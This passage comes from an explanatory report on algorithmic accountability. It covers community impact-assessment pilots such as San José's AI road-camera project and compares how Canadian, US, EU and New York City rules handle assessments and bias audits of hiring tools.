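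Zenith's product manager treated the workshops mainly as user testing. The company focused on refining the personas and planned to let users unlock new ones over time, which would encourage the heavy use that the students had warned about. Still, the product manager said that managers had dismissed basic safeguards to get a quick return, and that written criticism from outside gave "leverage in internal discussions". The case report records no change to the product as a result.

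### San José's cameras

San José was the only place where the host dropped the uses that people feared most. The project grew out of a July 2023 request from the city council, which asked staff to test whether object detection, software that identifies things in images, could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit, according to *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025). From December, a city-owned Toyota with half a dozen cameras collected footage in South San José. Four companies ran the footage through their software to look for potholes and illegal dumping, but also for cars and recreational vehicles (RVs) that people were living in.

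Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?* shows why that alarmed people. Officials said they wanted to know where to send homeless outreach teams. Mayor Matt Mahan said the city needed to find every lived-in vehicle "so that we can manage them". At his urging, the council had agreed to develop a ban on RVs near schools and new tow-away zones. The city estimated that it had more than 800 lived-in RVs, and the same map could be used to send outreach workers to them or to tow them.

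The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* barred staff from using the footage to identify individuals or investigate anyone's immigration status, and required them to delete it or blur faces and number plates within a month. But the police could still ask for stored footage.

The city's digital privacy office was already working with the lab on an assessment. In *Gear Shift* (2025), Young, Fox and colleagues quote the city's report on who took part. Two community organisations, Amigos de Guadalupe and the Vietnamese American Organization, joined sessions in Spanish and Vietnamese, with interpreters, and could question city staff. The city separately consulted two groups that represented homeless people, Destination: Home and the Lived Experience Advisory Board of Silicon Valley. The lab therefore heard mainly from people concerned with immigrants' rights.

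Many residents feared that the city would use the cameras to penalise people living in vehicles, not to help them find housing. They asked what the technology was for, and whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters.

During the assessment, the journalist Todd Feathers revealed the pilot on the front page of the Guardian. He described it as the first American project of its kind, and a campaign group called it dystopian. City staff told the news site SFGate that they would reassess the pilot. According to Young and Kneese, the city then shifted its focus from detecting lived-in vehicles, encampments and "vehicle blight" to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

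### Who or what changed the plan?

Data & Society has published two accounts of the change, both with Meg Young as first author. In June 2025, Young and colleagues wrote in *Gear Shift* that residents' feedback played "a key role" in narrowing the project. Four months later, Young and Kneese wrote that the Guardian article raised many of the same concerns as the assessment but did more to make the city act. The later account is more believable on this point, because the lab had every reason to credit its own method instead.

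The software's performance suggests another explanation. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the city's tests, which ran until July 2024.

| What the software looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Potholes | 97% detected |
| Trash and debris | 88% accuracy |
| Recreational vehicles | 70% accuracy |
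| Lived-in vehicles | 12.5% accuracy |
| Vehicles parked for over 72 hours | Unreliable, because the software lost track of vehicles that moved slightly |
| Graffiti and encampments | Dropped because of limited capacity and privacy concerns |

The city lost very little by giving up a detector that was right one time in eight. Poor accuracy is a weaker explanation for RVs, since Governing reported that the software identified lived-in RVs correctly about 70% of the time. Money may also have mattered. The Toyota Mobility Foundation gave the city $260,000 for street safety work, according to Arias, a communications manager at the nonprofit US Ignite. Arias also reports that the city focused more on bike lanes after webinars, a street event and a survey in 2025, all separate from the lab's sessions.

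Most likely, the article forced the city to make a decision, the poor results made that decision easy, and the assessment provided a ready alternative that residents supported. The assessment may also have made staff more receptive before the article appeared. Nobody can tell whether the city would have made the same decision without the assessment.

It is also unclear how complete the change was. In September 2025 the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the AI was trained to spot, which would not have reassured anyone who slept in a car. The list may be an outdated description of the first phase. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*, which covers the second phase, mentions potholes, dumping and debris but not lived-in vehicles.

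Young and Kneese conclude that assessors should report directly to senior officials, hold some sessions in public and publish early findings. City staff told them that an earlier, public assessment could have answered some of the Guardian's concerns. They also suggest working with journalists, but admit that assessors could lose access by doing so, because they usually need the developer's cooperation to see a system. Threatening to call a reporter gives an assessor more influence over the current host but may make it harder to find another.

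### How far the results go

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* summary states that participants in the lab's pilots found risks "that technical audits alone would miss", and that they needed no expertise in AI to do so. The second claim has good support, because people who knew nothing about language models could still explain why a survivor might not have anyone to trust.

The first claim is plausible but untested, because the lab does not report a technical audit of the same systems for comparison. Ordinary software testing would probably have caught Zuzi's repetition and its contradictory messages about privacy. To test the claim fairly, the lab could give the same system to auditors and a community group separately, compare the harms each identifies, and check after launch which ones occurred. The reports on the two chatbots do not cover the chatbots in use, so the harms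 they describe are still predictions.

The choice of sites is another limit. At its launch, the lab expected to focus on systems for decisions such as hiring, public benefits and criminal justice, but none of the three pilots involved such a system. An earlier list from Data & Society names at least seven projects, including work on data centres and wage discrimination, but only three have published case reports. All three hosts had also agreed to let critical researchers in. Their response to the findings was modest, and a company that refused access would probably do even less.

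The lab wrote the case reports itself, though it was open about its disappointments. The hosts also had some influence on the method. A spokesperson for San José's IT department commented on drafts of the toolkit, according to the acknowledgements on Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* site.

Even a successful method would be hard to extend to systems with millions of users. Data & Society lists a paper on this problem, *Participation versus Scale*, among the lab's resources. With three groups and one organisation for each, the toolkit requires six sessions, or nine hours of discussion, and a third session for each group would bring the total to thirteen and a half hours. A city can manage that for one set of cameras, but the findings from one place don't apply well elsewhere. Participants in South Africa asked whether Zuzi could tell national law from customary law, a question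 that students in San Francisco had no reason to raise. A company that sold one chatbot in fifty countries would have to repeat the assessment in each, or decide whose concerns could represent everyone else's.

### Asking before the purchase

All three pilots began after the host had chosen a technology, when rejecting it was already awkward. In *Gear Shift*, published by Data & Society on 25 June 2025, Young and colleagues argue that governments should consult people before they start to buy. A purchase begins with a goal, which officials turn into a list of functions and then into a request for bids. Once the bids are in, residents can comment on the details but not on whether the city has picked the right problem. A city that wants to measure traffic, for example, may learn from residents that pedestrian safety on the same road is more urgent.

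Their main example is electronic visit verification, the apps that American states use to check that home care workers are with their clients. Developers seem to have assumed that care happens inside the home, so the apps can flag a trip to the grocery store as an exception and delay a worker's pay. State agencies asked for feedback too late to fix this. Young and colleagues also report that disability groups and unions had warned federal and state agencies of serious harm, but federal guidance did not address their concerns. Asking for feedback earlier would therefore not have helped if officials were free to ignore it.

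Many of the activists at the October 2024 workshop behind *Gear Shift* similarly objected that consultation gives governments a "permission structure", a way to look responsive while buying what they had already chosen. Some had seen this happen under local laws that require public input and a council vote on surveillance technology. More than a dozen major American cities have adopted such laws, based on a model by the American Civil Liberties Union. Activists in Los Angeles said their city's law made surveillance look legitimate, though advocates elsewhere found that such laws slowed new purchases considerably.

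San Diego's experience supports the activists, but it also shows that public anger may not last. The city switched off the cameras in its streetlights in 2020 after a backlash. It then passed a surveillance law and created a privacy advisory board, and in 2024 it switched the cameras back on and added licence plate readers.

Young and colleagues do not resolve the disagreement. Co-author Oscar J. Romero Jr. argued at the workshop that some thoughtful engagement is better than none. That is probably true while officials are still undecided, but once they have made up their minds, a consultation can leave residents worse off because the city can cite their attendance as support. A programme in Long Beach, California, avoids much of this problem by giving residents part of the decision. The city pays them to define a problem, call for proposals, evaluate the bids and choose the vendor.

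## Have laws and audits met the reports' tests?

San José voluntarily let residents question its use of cameras. A law can require agencies and companies to do the same even if they would rather not, and several governments had begun writing such laws before Data & Society published its tests in 2021.

### Influence and resemblance

Canada's federal government adopted its rules on impact assessment in 2019, two years before Data & Society published *Assembling Accountability*, so the report could not have influenced their adoption. Data & Society notes that the rules reflect parts of a 2018 proposal by a different research group, the AI Now Institute. Members of the US Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019, a year after Data & Society wrote its primer for a congressional briefing. The bill deals with many of the same problems, but neither this overlap nor the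 timing shows that its drafters used the primer.

In late 2021, New York City's council passed Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then drafted the detailed rule. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* supported the law's aim but objected that the draft defined hiring tools too narrowly.

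*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) analysed the 46 comments from the final round of consultation in January 2023. Software vendors asked for narrower definitions and more exceptions, while civil society groups warned that employers would use a narrow definition to escape the law. The final rule kept a narrow definition. Data & Society took part in the process, but the city did not follow its advice on this point.

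### Canada, Congress and the EU

A Canadian federal agency that wants to automate decisions has to fill in an electronic questionnaire that turns the answers into a risk score. One question is whether the effects of a decision are reversible. Data & Society cites critics who object that a yes or no doesn't show how the agency reached its answer, and concludes that the questionnaire cannot serve as a forum. Canada's defence department exposed another weakness when it skipped the questionnaire for a tool meant to make hiring more diverse, arguing that the software did not make the "final" decision.

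Besides the questionnaire, the directive requires agencies to publish the results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. But a successful challenge may correct one decision without changing the system that produced it.

The 2019 US bill covered large companies and would have let each choose whether to publish its assessment. Data & Society wrote that the standard "would lack teeth" without a forum to examine the results. This is not quite consistent with the same report's identification of a federal regulator as the bill's forum. A regulator can question a company about an unpublished document, as tax inspectors do. But without publication, the public can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job.

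Versions of the bill from 2022 on would have required companies to send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission, which would publish some of the information. That meets part of the criticism, though again the resemblance does not prove influence. The 2019, 2022 and 2023 versions did not pass, and the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025.

The draft EU AI Act of April 2021 banned some uses of AI, imposed duties on high-risk systems and let other developers vouch for their own systems. Data & Society considered it a significant step forward, but closer to industrial safety regulation than to impact assessment. Developers would largely certify their own compliance, and the public would have few chances to question a system's purpose or seek redress. The institute also worried that dividing enforcement among financial, medical and other regulators, much as New and Castro had recommended,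 would scatter the expertise needed for audits.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, moved closer to impact assessment. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, and what they would do about it. They must then send the results to a national authority.

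An agency covered by Article 27 of the EU AI Act must send its results to the authority, but it can then go ahead without permission. Anadarko, by contrast, could not drill in Wyoming until the Bureau of Land Management agreed. Article 27 does not cover most private employers. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

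| Law or proposal | Forum | Public access | Consultation | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive (2019) | Voters and courts | Agencies publish the results | Largely up to the agency | A challenge to the decision, or a lawsuit |
| US bill (2019 version) | A federal regulator | The company decides | Outside experts, where reasonably possible | None directly, though courts could obtain the assessment |
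| EU AI Act, Article 27 (as adopted in 2024) | A national authority | Public authorities register a summary | Optional | A complaint to the authority |
| New York's Local Law 144 (in force since 2023) | A city agency that relies on complaints | Employers post a summary | None | Fines, but no right for job seekers to sue under this law |

The four are weakest on consultation. In these versions, none requires anyone to hold the kind of discussion that the lab organised in San José.

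### Why audits are not enough

New York chose audits over impact assessments. An audit is narrower because it measures a system against a benchmark that somebody has already picked. Data & Society sorts audits into three kinds by who carries them out, and argues that none of them holds a company to account by itself.

Third-party auditors, who are independent outsiders, have done the most to expose algorithmic harm. ProPublica used public records to test COMPAS. In the Gender Shades project, a team led by Joy Buolamwini ran a specially assembled set of faces through commercial face recognition services and compared the services' accuracy by race and gender. Such auditors can usually study a system only after its release, when it may already have hurt people. The company can also respond with design details that the auditors can't check.

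Data & Society calls a third-party audit "a forum without an actor". The phrase is slightly misleading, since Northpointe existed and replied to ProPublica at length, but it had no obligation to answer or to change the product. Public embarrassment may still lead a company to make changes, though usually not structural ones.

A second-party auditor is an outsider the company hires. The auditor can see the system's inner workings, but the company sets the scope and may keep the results confidential. Data & Society calls this "an actor without a forum, unless a regulatory mandate is secured".

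In first-party audits, a company's own staff test whether a product meets the company's own criteria. These audits can still be useful because, as Data & Society observes, technology companies often know surprisingly little about how their released models behave. Researchers have proposed "datasheets" that record a dataset's origins and "model cards" that record a model's test results and which uses to avoid. But a company that keeps such records for itself is still acting as the forum that judges its own conduct.

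### How New York's audit works

Local Law 144 is a good test of the claim about second-party audits because it adds the mandate they lacked. The law describes the auditor as independent and bars anyone with a financial stake in the outcome from doing the audit. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so the audit is second-party under Data & Society's classification.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool screens 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If a tool scores candidates without selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

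Under a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 satisfies the audit requirement by publishing the figure, and this law doesn't stop it from using the tool. The city was relying on job seekers to avoid employers with bad results, and on employers to improve their tools in response.

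### What a missing audit proves

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the audits. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the study was a joint project of Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, so Data & Society helped evaluate a law whose draft rule it had criticised. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each.

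| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures don't prove widespread noncompliance, because the city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose one employer gives the score a weight of 40%, and the interview and the CV 30% each. The law covers that employer. If another employer uses the same software but gives the score 30%, and the interview and the CV 35% each, the law does not apply. A low score could keep an applicant from getting the job at either company, and outsiders can't see the weights to tell which one the law covers.

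Researchers therefore cannot calculate a compliance rate. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, but 5% if it covered 360. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an observer who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

They list other explanations too. An employer might not use an automated tool, might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have finished an audit but posted it on an obscure page or decided not to publish it. A missing notice is even weaker evidence than a missing audit, because the law lets employers send the notice directly to candidates, and the students did not apply for any jobs.

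When the team emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Canada's defence department had reasoned similarly about its own hiring tool. The employers and the department each decided for themselves whether they were accountable, which is a more basic failure than a bad audit.

The sample came mainly from organisations that hire Cornell graduates, so it reveals little about restaurants or warehouses. The search also took place only a few months after the law took effect in July 2023. But a year later, in early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits, after hundreds of hours of searching. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening, according to an industry report. Their count also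 cannot show how many companies broke the law.

### What the published audits leave out

Nearly all the results that employers published were good. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the reason may have been that it had stopped using the tool in New York.

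Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad audit result. The city can fine them between $500 and $1,500 a day for each violation, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit would give the plaintiffs evidence. A law that requires disclosure without protecting or rewarding it may therefore lead only employers with good results to publish them.

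Even a published ratio can be unreliable, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. In the example above, suppose another 25 applicants did not state their sex and the tool rejected all of them. If they were all women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 125, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. If they were all men, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that many of the audited tools could be violating the four-fifths rule once the missing data are considered.

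Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023, and some described poor auditing practices. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city's rules forbid. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows of data "that would give stellar results", though nobody admitted to doing so. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the independent auditor.

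The interviewees also disagreed about what independence required. Some refused to advise the companies they assessed, while others thought working closely with a client on its data improved the audit. Both positions are reasonable, and the law required neither. American financial auditors have had a clearer rule since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars them from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

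### The city as a forum

Stronger enforcement could have made up for some of these faults. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached it. The department found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they checked the same companies.

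This is the most useful evidence about enforcement, because it compares two reviews of the same material. The department missed faults in public documents, so the vague definition of a hiring tool was only one of its difficulties. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

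The department has since become more aggressive overall. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm names algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement would probably make more audits public. But Local Law 144 would still not let the department order an employer to drop a biased tool, so the city would fail Metcalf and colleagues' stricter test of a forum.

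### Cost, secrecy and paperwork

Employers complain about the cost of audits. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients often first asked whether an audit was a good use of resources. But most employers rent their tools from vendors, so one audit of a product could serve hundreds of customers. New York already lets employers pool their data with other users of the same tool.

Pooling employers' data saves money but can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. Each company has an impact ratio of 0.6, but in the combined data the tool advances 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1, meaning equal rates. A cheaper system would need the vendor to pay for the main audit and each employer to check its own results.

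Vendors object that audits threaten their trade secrets. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that confidentiality agreements had kept them from getting the data they needed, and one described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. The objection is weak for New York's audit, because calculating an impact ratio requires the outcomes and the applicants' race and sex, not the source code. Some auditors worked through restricted databases that revealed only the relevant records. The objection is stronger when an auditor wants to know why a tool disadvantages a group, since that may require access to the design. A regulator could inspect the design in confidence, as Selbst suggested for impact assessments.

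A more damaging complaint is that mandatory assessment creates little besides paperwork. New York's experience mostly supports this complaint, but there are exceptions. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audit process had made clients think about responsible AI and given them a single document describing their system.

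The law changed some behaviour, but nobody knows whether it reduced discrimination. An employer that stops using software goes back to human judgement, which may be more or less biased, and no law requires it to publish the impact ratio of its recruiters.

The council could answer the complaint by attaching a consequence to the result, for example by requiring an employer with a ratio below 0.8 to justify the tool or suspend it. Vendors would then have a reason to aim for 0.8 and ignore harms that the ratio does not measure, and employers would have an even stronger reason to say that the law did not cover them. The city would first need to close that loophole, perhaps by requiring every employer that uses scoring software to register it, however much weight the employer gives the score.
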